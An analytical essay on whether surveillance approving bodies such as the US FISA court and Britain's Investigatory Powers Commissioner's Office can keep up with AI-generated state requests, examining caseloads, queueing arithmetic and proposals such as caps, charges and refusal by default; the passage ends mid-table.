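# Whether human approving bodies can keep pace with AI-driven state actions

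## What approving bodies do and how many decisions they make

In most democracies, the police and intelligence services need permission from an approving body before they take certain steps against a person, such as tapping a phone or hacking into a laptop. An approving body is a court, commissioner or office that is independent of the agency making the request. These bodies developed when human investigators wrote every request. AI systems can now search through data, pick out suspects and draft the paperwork, so a government that uses them could submit far more requests, far faster, than any approving body has had to handle. Whether independent approval can survive such an increase depends a good deal on what these bodies do with each request today and how many they already handle.

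The main reason for requiring an outsider's approval is secrecy. Someone whose house the police search knows about it and can go to court afterwards, but people usually never find out that the police have tapped their phone. A judge or commissioner therefore has to ask the questions that the target would have asked. Approval also has to come before the surveillance, because the intrusion can't be undone once someone has read a private message. Investigators who have worked on a case for months are also poorly placed to judge whether it justifies the intrusion.

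Mistakes matter even in less dramatic kinds of surveillance, such as the use of communications data, the records of who called whom, when and from where. *The other side of communications data* (Smith, 2014, last updated November 2026), the lawyer Graham Smith's running tally of British errors with this data, counts 89 occasions from 2008 to 2025 on which an error led to an innocent person's arrest, a search of the wrong home or something about as serious. These are a tiny fraction of the requests, but Smith points out that their rarity does not make them less serious for the people affected.

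### A request to the US surveillance court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after Senate investigators found that the intelligence agencies had been spying on American political activists. The court hears government requests to watch suspected spies, terrorists and other agents of foreign powers. The Chief Justice picks its eleven judges from federal district courts in at least seven judicial circuits, for terms of up to seven years. The judges keep their regular caseloads at home and take turns on duty in Washington, generally a week at a time, so one judge handles most of what arrives that week. The court's permanent staff attorneys see far more applications than any single judge does.

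Suppose FBI agents want to tap the phone of a man they believe works for a foreign intelligence service. They write up the facts, and Justice Department lawyers turn them into an application. An officer swears to why he or she believes the man is an agent of a foreign power and uses this phone. The application also has to include rules that limit what the FBI keeps about the other people on the line. A senior official, often the FBI director, certifies that the wiretap is meant to collect foreign intelligence and that ordinary investigation could not reasonably get it. Then the Attorney General has to approve the application.

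The government sends the court a draft application, normally at least seven days before it wants an answer. A staff attorney reads the draft, sends the Justice Department questions and writes an analysis for the duty judge. The judge can approve the application, ask for more facts, hold a hearing, narrow the order or refuse it. The legal test is probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis in evidence for believing what the agents have sworn to. Nobody represents the target, though the judge can appoint an outside lawyer when a case raises a new point of law. A judge who refuses must give reasons in writing, and the government can appeal to a separate court of review.

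Because so much happens at the draft stage, a weak request can be changed or dropped before it is counted. The court's published figures for 2018 list 1,318 applications, of which the judges denied 30 in full and 42 in part. Those figures are eight years old and the yearly total has fallen since, so they indicate only the rough scale of the work, which is at most a couple of thousand requests a year for eleven part-time judges.

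Outsiders can see little else of the court's work. *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Senators Wyden and Schiff were pressing the administration to declassify an overdue opinion of the court. The opinion bears on Section 702, the part of the surveillance statute that covers foreigners abroad. Section 702 had by then lapsed and a decision on its future was approaching, but the opinion that might have informed that decision was still secret.

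### The British double lock

Until the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister could authorise the interception of someone's calls without asking a judge. Under the Act, a minister still decides first (for some police powers a senior officer does), but a judicial commissioner must also approve the warrant before it takes effect. The British call this the double lock. The commissioners are serving or retired senior judges in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which Lord Leveson heads. IPCO also inspects the agencies afterwards.

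If MI5, the domestic security service, wants to intercept a suspect's calls, an officer drafts an application that explains what the interception should achieve and whose privacy it will invade. Home Office officials check the draft and send it to the Home Secretary, who must conclude that the warrant is necessary for a purpose in the Investigatory Powers Act, such as national security, and proportionate, meaning that the gain justifies the intrusion. The papers then go to a judicial commissioner, who reviews the Home Secretary's conclusions rather than making a fresh decision. The Act requires commissioners to apply the principles that a court uses when someone challenges a government decision, and to review the conclusions carefully enough to protect privacy. A commissioner who refuses must explain why in writing, and the Home Secretary can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner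 to review the case personally.

Commissioners can consult IPCO's lawyers, inspectors and a panel of technical experts, or send questions back to the agency. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), they sought clarification from outside the office in 93 cases in 2024, and in most of those the applicant supplied enough information, or revised the request enough, to win approval.

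The same report's figures add up to about 7,200 cases considered by the commissioners, excluding the category they have no power to refuse. Most were warrants to intercept communications (3,059) or hack into devices (3,036). The commissioners refused 13: eight hacking warrants, three requests to keep material covered by lawyer-client privilege, one interception warrant and one warrant for a large personal dataset. People disagree about what such a low refusal rate shows, and the rate alone is not enough to settle the question.

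In October 2024 IPCO cut the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 and each commissioner's commitment from 90 days a year to 80, after a review that came with a promise not to reduce the service for authorisations. This lowered the total from 1,350 commissioner-days a year to 1,040. At the 2024 caseload, each commissioner has about seven decisions for every working day, and the real figure must be higher because those days also cover inspections and other duties. That workload is not alarming, because many warrants are renewals of ones a commissioner has seen before, and warrant applications stayed fairly level from 2022 to 2024. But IPCO had set its capacity to match that steady demand in order to save money.

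### Police requests for communications data

A much larger number of requests, those for communications data, never go to a judge. Communications data is information about a message or call other than its content, such as the name on the account, the numbers called and the mast the phone was using. Police forces request it constantly, especially in drug cases, but also to find missing people or trace the sender of a threat. A senior officer in the same force, but outside the investigation, used to approve these requests. In 2019 the government set up a separate body, the Office for Communications Data Authorisations, to decide them instead, and in March 2024 it merged into IPCO.

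Officials called Authorising Individuals make its decisions. They get a structured six-week induction and are expected to keep up with changes in the law and the technology. A detective's application reaches them through a case management system, with a priority set by the police force. Forces handle the most urgent class of requests themselves. IPCO aims to process the next most urgent within six hours, the grade below that by the end of the following working day, and the rest by the end of the sixth working day. Like the commissioners, Authorising Individuals assess necessity and proportionality. They also check details such as whether the dates are right and whether the number belongs to the suspect. They can authorise the application, reject it or return it for rework.

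In 2024 they received 329,098 applications, or about 900 a day, including weekends. The total has risen by 8 to 12% every year since 2020, or 45% overall. (The text of IPCO's report gives the increase as 31.5%, but that does not match its table.) The applications have also become more complex, and in 2024 IPCO complained that forces were marking too many of them as urgent, which strained its staff. Its budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million. IPCO warned that further cuts might force it to inspect less or take longer over applications. It can take longer without new legislation because it sets the time limits itself.

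The figures for 2025 are higher again. *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites the commissioner's report for that year, which gives 349,097 applications submitted and 316,961 authorised, a difference of 32,136. In 2024, 37,753 applications ended the year without authorisation. Officials had returned 29,129 of them for rework and rejected only 65, applicants had withdrawn 8,558, and one was still waiting. Unless practice changed abruptly in 2025, outright refusals were a very small part of that year's difference too.

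Officials returned the other 37,688 applications. They can give more than one reason for returning an application, and the most common in 2024 was failure to show necessity, followed by failure to show proportionality, both of which are central to the legal test. Presumably some of the returned applications were improved and resubmitted and others were dropped, but the published totals do not separate the two, so nobody can work out from them how many intrusions the office prevented.

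EconoTimes also reports 346,998 communications data authorisations for 2025, about 30,000 more than the office approved. That figure comes from a different measure. In the 2024 report, this measure is based on returns from the public authorities and includes authorisations that never pass through the office, such as urgent ones and some on national security grounds. In a speech in November 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, gave another figure for 2025, "more than 350,000". EconoTimes could not establish how it related to the others.

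### Meaningful approval and formality

These totals don't show whether the approvals were meaningful. An approval is meaningful when the person giving it has the time, information and authority to refuse, and when a refusal stops the action. If one of those conditions is missing and the request would have gone through whatever its merits, the approval is a formality.

British practice with undercover police officers is a good example of meaningful approval. A force needs a judicial commissioner's consent to keep an officer in a role for longer than twelve months. IPCO first inspects the operation and reports on it, so the commissioner has findings that do not come from the force alone. The commissioner can then end the deployment by refusing consent. The commissioners refused none of the 102 long-term renewals in 2024, but the approval is still meaningful because the inspection gives a bad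 case a fair chance of being refused.

Approval could become a formality if requests increase but the time to review them doesn't. For example, if an official normally has ten minutes for each request for phone records, and police start using an AI system that drafts ten times as many, the official will have one minute for each unless their hours or deadlines change. The official still has full legal power to refuse and still signs every form, but can only check in that minute that the form is complete. Without time to check whether its contents are true, the official will approve a well-written bad request as easily as a good one.

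An approver can have enough time but too little information. IPCO describes a 2024 case in which the prison service obtained an authorisation for intrusive surveillance, which involves putting a listening device or camera in a private place. The written application did not clearly describe the conduct or the equipment, and it omitted the equipment's location. An approver with only those papers could not have judged whether the intrusion was proportionate. The minister had reportedly received an oral briefing, however, and may have known more than the papers showed, so the approval was not necessarily uninformed.

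An AI-driven state action is an action affecting people that an AI system working for a government selects, proposes or carries out. For example, a system might comb through phone records the police already hold, identify a number as a drug courier's and draft the application for that number's location history. Even if a detective submits the application, the action is AI-driven because the system chose the person and made the case for obtaining the data. IPCO defines its own interest similarly. Its inspectors now look at AI tools that support applications for surveillance powers, as well as tools that help carry out the surveillance or analyse the results, and the office is particularly concerned with how AI may increase the scale, speed or depth of intrusion.

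How people are selected deserves as much attention as drafting. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, describes a failure at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, that IPCO disclosed in its report for 2025. GCHQ's method for discovering unknown people of interest, a task for which agencies typically use communications data, went wrong on one internet application that worked in an unusual way. As a result, members of the public were suspected of terrorism-related crime. In five stops at ports or airports, officers detained people, copied their devices and took their biometrics. Nothing in the account suggests that AI was involved, and IPCO accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. But because the fault was in the method, an approver who read one of the resulting cases by itself would probably have found it convincing.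 A system that selects people in large numbers could repeat such a fault many times before anyone noticed a pattern.

### What one approval covers

A single approval may cover one phone, one person, a whole operation or a whole programme of surveillance. None of the counts so far distinguish between these, so we can infer almost nothing from them about how much surveillance there is or how hard the approvers are working.

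Even within a single system, the count depends on the unit used, as British communications data shows. One application can ask for several items of data. An official report quoted by Smith defines an item as a request for data on a single phone number or other identifier, so thirty days of incoming and outgoing calls on one mobile count as one item. The official statistics counted requests up to 2014, when there were 517,236. They switched to items in 2015, when there were 761,702. Much or all of this increase of almost half could be due to the change of unit. In 2024 the police and other bodies outside the intelligence services obtained about 1.4 million items, or roughly four for each authorisation.

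A thematic warrant can cover a group of people who share a purpose, or everyone involved in one investigation, and a commissioner approves it once. IPCO reviewed these warrants in 2023 because agencies were interpreting the legal categories differently, and at the time of its 2024 report it was still waiting for the Home Office's views. A bulk interception warrant is broader still. It lets an agency collect communications in quantity and search them later for a list of permitted purposes. Commissioners approved 27 bulk interception warrants in 2024, compared with 3,058 targeted ones, but the number of people whose messages may be collected is surely far larger under the bulk warrants.

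The American court worked the same way under Section 702. Its judges approved yearly certifications, along with the rules for choosing targets and handling the data, and the agencies then picked well over 200,000 foreigners a year to monitor without returning to court for each one. Canada's approvals are the broadest. Its Intelligence Commissioner reviews ministerial authorisations for whole sets of activities by the country's two main intelligence agencies. He received 14 in 2025, The Canadian Press (2026) reported, and approved 13 in full and one in part.

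| Approving body | Who decides | Year | Requests decided | Refused in full | What one approval can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | 11 judges, in rotation | 2018 | 1,318 | 30 | One target, or a year of surveillance under Section 702 |
| UK judicial commissioners | 13 since October 2024 | 2024 | About 7,200 | 13 | A person, a group, an operation or a bulk collection |
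| UK communications data staff | Officials | 2024 | 320,539 | 65 | One or more items of data |
| Canada's Intelligence Commissioner | 1 commissioner | 2025 | 14 | 0 | A set of an agency's activities |

Each decision by the Canadian commissioner covers far more than one by a British official. The commissioner can spend weeks on a file, while the British official has to quickly answer a narrow question about a few phone numbers. The table's figures of 14 for Canada and 320,539 for Britain therefore can't be used to compare how much Canadians and Britons are watched, or to judge how heavy the commissioner's workload is.

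The effect of AI on the workload also depends on the unit of approval. If every phone number needs its own approval, a system that finds ten times as many suspects would produce roughly ten times as many requests, and the queue would grow. If one approval covers a whole operation or programme, the same system can multiply the number of people affected without changing the approving body's caseload. An agency under pressure to send fewer requests could do so by making each request broader.

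## The case that approving each action separately cannot keep pace

Suppose a legislature decides that every phone number, visa or bank account an AI system singles out needs its own human approval before officials can act on it. The approving body's caseload would then rise with the system's output. Several researchers who study AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, doubt that people can keep up with output of this kind. Applied to approving bodies, their argument has three premises:

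1. AI makes it cheap for an agency to propose an action against a person.
2. The time a human needs to review a proposal properly does not fall by nearly as much.
3. Governments cannot add reviewers as fast as AI adds proposals.

If all three premises hold, either proposals wait longer and longer for a decision or reviewers give each one less and less attention. But each premise fits some approvals better than others.

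### Cheaper proposals

Before a detective can ask for someone's phone records, somebody has to notice the phone number, work out why it matters and write an explanation that will satisfy an official. This work has always limited how many requests are made, although nobody intended it to. An AI system with access to the case files could do most of it in minutes.

The clearest evidence that easier drafting overloads the people who handle the resulting documents comes from Ireland. Its Data Protection Commission, which handles complaints about the misuse of personal data, received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024. It concluded 11,734, only 12% more. The commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) links the surge to people using AI to make complaints, which it says also made the paperwork longer and more complex. Only 9,435 of the concluded cases had arrived that year, so about two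 in five of the year's new cases were still open when it ended. Response times worsened, and the commission's budget had grown by less than 4%.

The 45% figure overstates the rise in serious work, because "cases" include requests for advice. The number that reached formal complaint handling rose by 27%, to 3,385. AI did not cause all of the backlog either. The Irish Times' *Hundreds of DPC complaints still unresolved* (2026) counted 111 unresolved complaints from 2018 to 2020, before chatbots were in common use. The commission has not estimated how much of the increase AI caused.

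Other regulators report the same trend. Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* says that complaints to the body that supervises the EU's own institutions rose from 555 in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025. The supervisor linked the rise to AI tools and declared most of the complaints inadmissible. Staff can presumably dispose of inadmissible complaints faster than valid ones, so the added work may be smaller than the figures suggest.

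These filings came from members of the public, so they are only indirect evidence about police forces and intelligence agencies. A person with a chatbot may complain once, get the law wrong and lose nothing, whereas a police force applies to the same office every day and has a reputation to protect. Its managers can also tell detectives to stop sending weak requests. Police requests would therefore probably be better than the Irish complaints and take longer to dismiss. The steep rise in submissions once writing them took less effort does carry over, as does the much smaller rise in the receiving office's output.

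The argument also tends to leave out a limit on the government's side. The Attorney General or a British minister has to approve a wiretap application before it reaches a judge. AI can draft the papers, but a person is still legally expected to consider each one, and a Home Secretary asked to decide ten times as many warrants would run out of time too. Requests for communications data don't need a minister's approval, so the first premise is much stronger for phone records than for wiretaps.

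### The student visa records of 2025

Governments have already used automated selection to act against thousands of people at once. In spring 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) terminated thousands of foreign students' records in SEVIS, the database that tracks whether such students comply with the terms of their stay. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) contains an account by Andre Watson, a senior DHS official, of how DHS did this.

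Over two to three weeks, between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran just under 1.3 million students' names in batches through a national crime database. The database includes missing people and people who were arrested but not convicted. The search returned over 16,000 matches. Staff discarded matches that seemed to be for someone else, sorted the rest by charge and outcome, and referred more than 6,400 names to the State Department. The State Department revoked over 3,000 valid visas and sent the lists back.

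One list of 735 names went to the State Department late in the afternoon of 1 April. The department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day, and at 3:50 a DHS division chief ordered the termination of everyone on the list. Those fifteen minutes allowed about 1.2 seconds per person. Judge Jeffrey White, in a ruling quoted by Reason, instead attributed the fifteen minutes to the State Department. The list included Akshar Patel, whose reckless driving case had been dismissed and who had already told the government about it.

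Watson testified that his staff had reviewed the matches case by case. But according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide by the American Institute of Physics, it remains unclear whether that review spared anyone. The government's lawyer told the court that Patel had remained in the country lawfully throughout and that the termination was a red flag for his university to follow up. He also conceded that officials had picked the wrong reason from a drop-down menu, which recorded that Patel had failed to maintain his status. A later check found that staff had matched 23 students to the wrong person.

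The courts intervened only afterwards. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025) reported that White issued a nationwide injunction in May against further terminations. AIP's *Developments following reactivations* adds that the campaign had not resumed, although the State Department said in January 2026 that it had revoked more than 100,000 visas in 2025, including 8,000 student visas. The department has not disclosed whether it still revokes student visas because of simple database matches.

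The terminations show how quickly a small team can produce thousands of proposals, and what officials may do with them when nobody outside the executive has to agree. No independent body had to approve them, so the case is not evidence that an approving body can be overwhelmed. Nothing in Watson's account suggests that AI was involved either, and matching names against a database is an old technique. An AI system could have added a plausible paragraph about each student, which would have made the lists look more like individual decisions.

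Lack of capacity is a poor excuse for what happened, though. At half an hour each, 6,400 names would take 3,200 hours to review, which is about a year's work for two people or three weeks' work for 27. The government could have properly reviewed every student it referred if it had been willing to wait a little or lend more staff.

### Review time and the supply of reviewers

Half an hour is an assumption, but figures from the British office that decides requests for communications data suggest it is reasonable. IPCO's *OCDA assesses one million applications* (2023) puts the office's staff at about 100. If each works 1,600 hours a year, together they have 160,000 hours, or about 27 minutes for each of the 349,097 applications of 2025. The true figure is lower because some staff manage, train or support the others, though the headcount may also have changed since 2023.

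The table compares that office with a body the size of the American surveillance court, on the generous assumption that its eleven judges gave up their other work and reviewed requests full time.

| Requests a year | Time for each with 11 reviewers | Time for each with 100 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349,097 | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 109 |
| 1 million | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 313 |
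| 10 million | 6 seconds | 58 seconds | 3,125 |

Ten million is an illustration rather than a forecast, and is about 29 times the British figure. British requests grew by 7 to 10% a year between 2020 and 2024, depending on which of IPCO's figures is right. At that pace they would take 35 to 50 years to reach ten million. If they doubled every year, they would take less than five.

Review could get faster, because many requests are routine and a reviewer who has seen a hundred similar ones knows where to look for mistakes. If AI tools helped reviewers decide in ten minutes instead of thirty, ten million requests would need about 1,040 people rather than 3,125. But in Britain the time needed has been rising. IPCO spends longer on communications data requests as they become more complex. Renewals for undercover officers rose from about six a month in 2023 to more than ten in 2024, and writing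 the applications faster would not shorten the inspection behind each one. IPCO has invested in software to streamline warrants, but warns that rising demand may cancel out the savings.

The third premise, that governments can't hire fast enough, combines two claims. The first is that too few qualified people exist, which is plausible for senior judges but not for the officials who decide on phone records. Britain launched its office for those decisions in 2018, and it was assessing applications by March 2019. The second is that reviewers would cost too much. If each one costs £60,000 a year including overheads, 3,125 of them would cost about £190 million a year, which is roughly twelve times IPCO's whole budget but modest for a national government.

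The record better supports the other claim, that governments won't pay. By law, the Home Secretary gives IPCO the staff he or she considers necessary, and the Treasury must agree to the numbers. The Home Secretary is also responsible for the police and MI5, whose requests IPCO checks. Since 2017, IPCO has taken on eight further duties without additional funding. A department that buys an AI system to speed up investigations has little reason to budget for people who might slow them down.

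*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes are costly, works out how much time extra reviewers buy. Let the load grow by a fraction $g$ each year, and let capacity start at $s$ times the load and then stay fixed. The load overtakes capacity after

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. At 30% growth, doubling capacity postpones that moment by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years, because what remains keeps growing at the same rate. Hiring a fixed number of extra reviewers each year delays the crossing but can't prevent it. Only a workforce that also grows by a percentage each year, at least as fast as the load, keeps up indefinitely.

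The mathematics is right, but the result depends on growth continuing at the same rate indefinitely. At the British growth rate of 7 to 10%, doubling the staff would keep up with demand for seven to ten years, which is long enough to plan for. The Irish surge may also have been closer to a single jump than to steady growth. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* reports that contacts with the regulator in the first months of 2026 were 60% above their 2024 level, which is only about a tenth above the 2025 average. A country also has a limited number of phones and suspects, though an agency can ask about the same ones repeatedly.

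### Delay before capacity runs out

An approving body gets into trouble well before its reviewers are busy every minute of the day. In the simplest model of a queue, a single reviewer takes requests in the order in which they arrive. The requests come at random, and some take much longer than others. The average time from submission to decision is then

$$T = \frac{S}{1-u}$$

where $S$ is the average review time and $u$ is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's working time that the requests take up. With a 30-minute review, an applicant waits an hour on average for a decision at 50% utilisation, 2.5 hours at 80% and 10 hours at 95%. These are working hours, so the last figure means more than a full day. The reason is that a reviewer can't save up a quiet Monday for use on a busy Thursday. The less slack there is in the week, the longer it takes to clear the pile that a busy day leaves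 behind.

A large office can review requests with much less delay than one person. By the standard formula for several reviewers sharing one queue, a request would wait only about three minutes for a reviewer if 100 reviewers were each busy 95% of the time. The American court, where one duty judge handles most of a week's applications, is closer to the single reviewer. Merging small approving bodies into larger ones would therefore reduce delay without adding staff, at least for work that does not need a particular judge.

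The assumption of random arrival is also optimistic, because a system that searches a whole database may produce all its results at once. If a single reviewer received the 735 students' names in one batch and spent half an hour on each, the review would take about 46 eight-hour days.

Above 100% utilisation, rearranging the queue does not help. If requests exceed the 100 reviewers' capacity by 10%, the office falls behind by 160 requests every working day. After a year of 250 working days, the backlog is 40,000 and a new request waits five weeks. Managers would come under strong pressure to clear the backlog long before that. IPCO expects that longer time limits for communications data would slow police investigations and harm victims of crime. The quickest way to clear a backlog is to spend less time on each request. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tires,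 and found that beyond a certain point, sending more actions for review let more dangerous ones through.

### Changing what needs approval

The approving body could limit how many requests it accepts instead of delaying or rushing its decisions. Legislators could also change what needs approval, as Congress did in 2008 with Section 702. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, explains that the internet had brought more and more foreign communications through American equipment, where the government needed an individual court order to collect them. The note describes these orders as a significant constraint by the turn of the century. Under Section 702, the surveillance court instead approves the procedures agencies use to choose their targets.

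When the orders became a burden, Congress removed the judge from the decision about each foreign target rather than giving the court more judges. The surveillance continued under the court's supervision, which makes this an encouraging precedent for anyone who thinks individual approval can't keep pace, but it is also a warning to those who value individual approval.

Congress is debating whether to restore some individual approvals. The Section 702 programme collects Americans' messages when they communicate with foreign targets, and agencies search its database for those messages. Klein (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, argued that requiring a court order would effectively prevent such searches early in an investigation, when they are most useful. ARI's *Security Without a Blank Check* replies that the reform bill before Congress would require a warrant only to read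 an American's messages. An analyst could still check whether the person appears in the database. The same piece warns that an AI system could scan the database continuously and flag people for investigators. Under the bill, the number of warrant applications would depend on how many of those people's messages somebody wanted to read, not on how many people the system flagged.

### How many requests there would be

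The strongest recent statements of the view that people can't keep up come from work on AI agents in companies. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents generate actions and output faster than their users can meaningfully review them. They also argue that supervising automated systems erodes the skills needed to supervise them, so reviewers get worse as their load grows. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, examine several failures, including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Closer to government, *Flow-by-Flow* argues that rules requiring human oversight specify what reviewers must do but not how the number of reviewers will keep pace with the volume they must review.

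Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite on agents concerns software developers, who approve an agent's steps while trying to get their own work done. An official in an approving body has no stake in the task, and the agency has to wait for an answer. A developer who clicks "approve" every few seconds is a poor comparison for a judge with a week to read an application, but a better one for an official with a long queue of phone record requests and a six-hour deadline. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that developers build in deliberate pauses and that employers rotate reviewers and maintain the reviewers' skills, rather than concluding that human review is hopeless.

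The best reply to this argument is that nobody has measured how many AI-driven actions would need approval. Britain and the United States publish how many requests they receive, but not how many an AI system selected or drafted. Even the surveillance court may not know that number. Just Security's *Questions Congress Should Ask Before Renewing Section 702* suggests that members of Congress ask whether anyone has given the court a comprehensive description of the AI systems in use. Research on AI companies has a similar limitation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, but it tracks changes in the amount needed rather than the absolute level.

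British requests for communications data rose by about 6% in 2025, less than the 8 or 9% IPCO had expected. The one large approving body with good public figures therefore shows no explosive growth in requests yet. This is only weak evidence that approval can keep pace, because police forces may not have connected AI systems to the application process, and one national decision to do so could change the figures within months. Even a doubling of requests would cause trouble, because an office of 100 people would then have less than 14 minutes for each.

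## The case that the approving body should set the pace

A legislature could decide how long a careful decision takes, count its reviewers, and allow agencies only as many requests as those reviewers can handle. Analysts of backlogs usually take the number of requests as given instead, and calculate how many reviewers are needed.

The argument for letting the approving body set the pace is that the effort of obtaining consent has always been part of the protection. An agency makes a request when it expects the benefit to outweigh the effort of asking. A detective who needs two hours to write an application is unlikely to write one on a hunch, but once AI does the writing, hunches become worth submitting. Reviewers will approve a fair number of them, because they judge each request on its own and don't know what else the detective might have asked for. Only the agency can compare its cases,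 and it has little reason to do so while it can ask for everything.

Reviewing requests one at a time also leaves nobody responsible for the total. A commissioner can judge whether it is proportionate to tap one suspect's phone. Ten million requests for phone records could each pass that kind of test and together show the police where much of the population goes and whom they talk to. A legislature can decide how much surveillance it will accept by limiting the total. More authorisations also mean more mistakes. According to IPCO, there were 1,730 reportable errors with communications data in Britain in 2024, about one for every 200 authorisations. At that rate, ten times as many authorisations would produce about 17,000 errors a year, even if everyone took the same care as now.

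But scarcity is a seriously flawed safeguard, because an agency that has to choose will keep the requests most useful to it, and those may well be the most intrusive. The reviewer still has to apply the legal test to every request that arrives.

### Caps, charges and refusal by default

The simplest way to set the pace is to cap the number of applications. The British communications data office has at most about 160,000 staff hours a year, enough for 320,000 decisions at half an hour each. Police forces and other bodies submitted about 29,000 more than that in 2025. About 32,000 applications ended without authorisation that year, so holding those back would have been enough to meet the cap, though the forces can't know in advance which requests will fail. Still, a cap at this level would be a modest change today, and it would matter much more if AI multiplied the number of requests the forces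 wanted to make.

Under a cap, a force would drop its weakest requests first. It would also try to fit more into each request, for example by asking for ten phone numbers instead of three. A cap therefore has to count phone numbers or people rather than applications. It should also include refused requests, so that sending a weak one uses up part of the force's allowance.

A cap can apply to the number of requests awaiting a decision instead of the number per year. The average time that a request spends with the office is

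$$W = \frac{L}{\lambda}$$

where $L$ is the average number of requests in the office and $\lambda$ is the number it decides per day. Suppose the office decides 1,400 requests each working day and the forces may have no more than 2,800 pending between them. The average request then takes at most two working days, however many more the forces would like to send. The rest of the queue hasn't vanished. It has moved to the police station, where detectives who know the cases have to decide which should go next.

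A charge, by contrast, lets the number of requests rise and makes the agency pay for the extra reviewers. If a reviewer costs £60,000 a year and decides 3,200 requests, each decision costs about £19. Charging that much would have raised £6.5 million in 2025, and if requests rose to ten million, the income would still cover their review. The review budget would therefore no longer fall while demand rises. The office would still need some months to hire and train new reviewers after receiving the requests that funded them.

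But £19 would not deter many requests. If AI saves a detective two hours of work worth £60, the force still saves money after paying the charge. A legislature that wanted to restore the old deterrent would have to charge more than the review costs, or raise the charge as an agency's volume grew. High charges would hurt small police forces more than an intelligence agency with a large budget. If the approving body kept the money, it would also have a conflict of interest, because it would lose income whenever it discouraged requests. It would be safer if agencies paid the Treasury and the law tied the approving body's budget to its caseload.

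The third method is to treat silence as refusal. British and American agencies already have to wait for consent before most wiretaps. A new rule would add an expiry date, so that a request left undecided for, say, ten days would lapse and the agency would have to resubmit it or drop it.

Suppose an office can carefully decide 1,000 requests a week and takes them in random order, and any it doesn't reach are refused by default. An agency that sends 3,000 will lose two-thirds of them, including about two-thirds of its best. If it sends only its best 1,000, it gets a decision on all of them. If unread requests were approved instead, the agency would gain by sending as many as possible. Refusal by default also gives a government a reason to fund its reviewers properly, because its own investigations suffer when it doesn't.

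The argument for refusal by default fails when several agencies share one office. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 requests and divides its decisions in proportion to the requests it receives. If two police forces each send 1,000 requests, each gets 500 decisions. If one starts using AI and sends 3,000, it gets 750 and the other gets 250. Each force would then have to send as many requests as it could to protect its share. Refusal by default therefore needs a separate allowance for each agency. Reviewers also need protection from pressure to rush approvals on the last day.

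British police forces have already competed for reviewers' time in a milder way. Between 2019 and April 2024, the share of communications data requests that they graded for the six-hour target more than doubled, to 25%, which delayed routine work. IPCO's inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grade. After IPCO raised this with the forces and the National Police Chiefs' Council, the share fell to 18% by November 2024. So agencies do relabel requests when reviewers' time is scarce, but an approving body that watches for this can curb it.

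### Officials instead of judges

Paying for more reviewers helps only if the reviewers are good enough. Britain's communications data office is a useful test because trained officials make its decisions, and finding a judge for each one would be hard. In 2024 the judicial commissioners each averaged about seven cases per day worked. At that rate, the office's 2025 applications would have required about 630 commissioners, each working 80 days a year, and Britain has 13. Most requests for phone records are simpler than warrants, so the true number would be lower, but surely still far more than 13.

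The office has also been fast. In 2019, its first year, it met its target times for all but four applications, which had arrived through a separate computer system that staff did not check often enough, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. Many authorities found the new office quicker than the senior officers it replaced. An outside check can evidently be faster than an internal one if it has staff whose whole job is deciding requests.

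It is harder to say whether the officials are stricter than the senior officers were. In 2017 the senior officers returned 5% of the applications that reached them and refused 1.71%, IPCO reported. In 2024 the officials returned 9% but refused only 0.02%. The figures may not be fully comparable, since a senior officer may have refused an application that the officials would return for rework. Neither group saw the worst drafts, because each force has specialists, called single points of contact, who check applications first and deal with the phone companies. In 2017 these specialists returned a third of what detectives gave them.

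By not using judges, Britain gave up mostly standing and legal experience. A retired senior judge has little to fear from annoying a police force or a minister, whereas an official has a career to protect and a manager to answer to. The law is also less settled than such routine work suggests. IPCO and the Home Office have disagreed over how the definition of communications data applies to electronic payments, and an official with a six-hour target is not well placed to settle that question. Judges still decide one small category of these requests. A commissioner must approve any attempt to use communications data to identify a journalist's source, which happened about a dozen times in 2024.

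Reportable errors, meaning mistakes that led to someone's data being disclosed, rose from 903 in 2018, the year before the office began work, to 1,730 in 2024. Much of this rise came from growth in the number of requests. As a share of authorisations, errors rose from 0.40% in 2020 to 0.50% in 2024, and IPCO attributes some of that increase to confusion when more kinds of data came under the communications data rules.

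| Who made the error, 2024 | Wrong number or other identifier | Wrong time or date | No authority under the Act | Excess data, no data or other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 405 | 56 | 87 | 10 | 558 |
| Single points of contact | 226 | 349 | 207 | 23 | 805 |
| Phone and postal companies | 95 | 65 | 0 | 200 | 360 |

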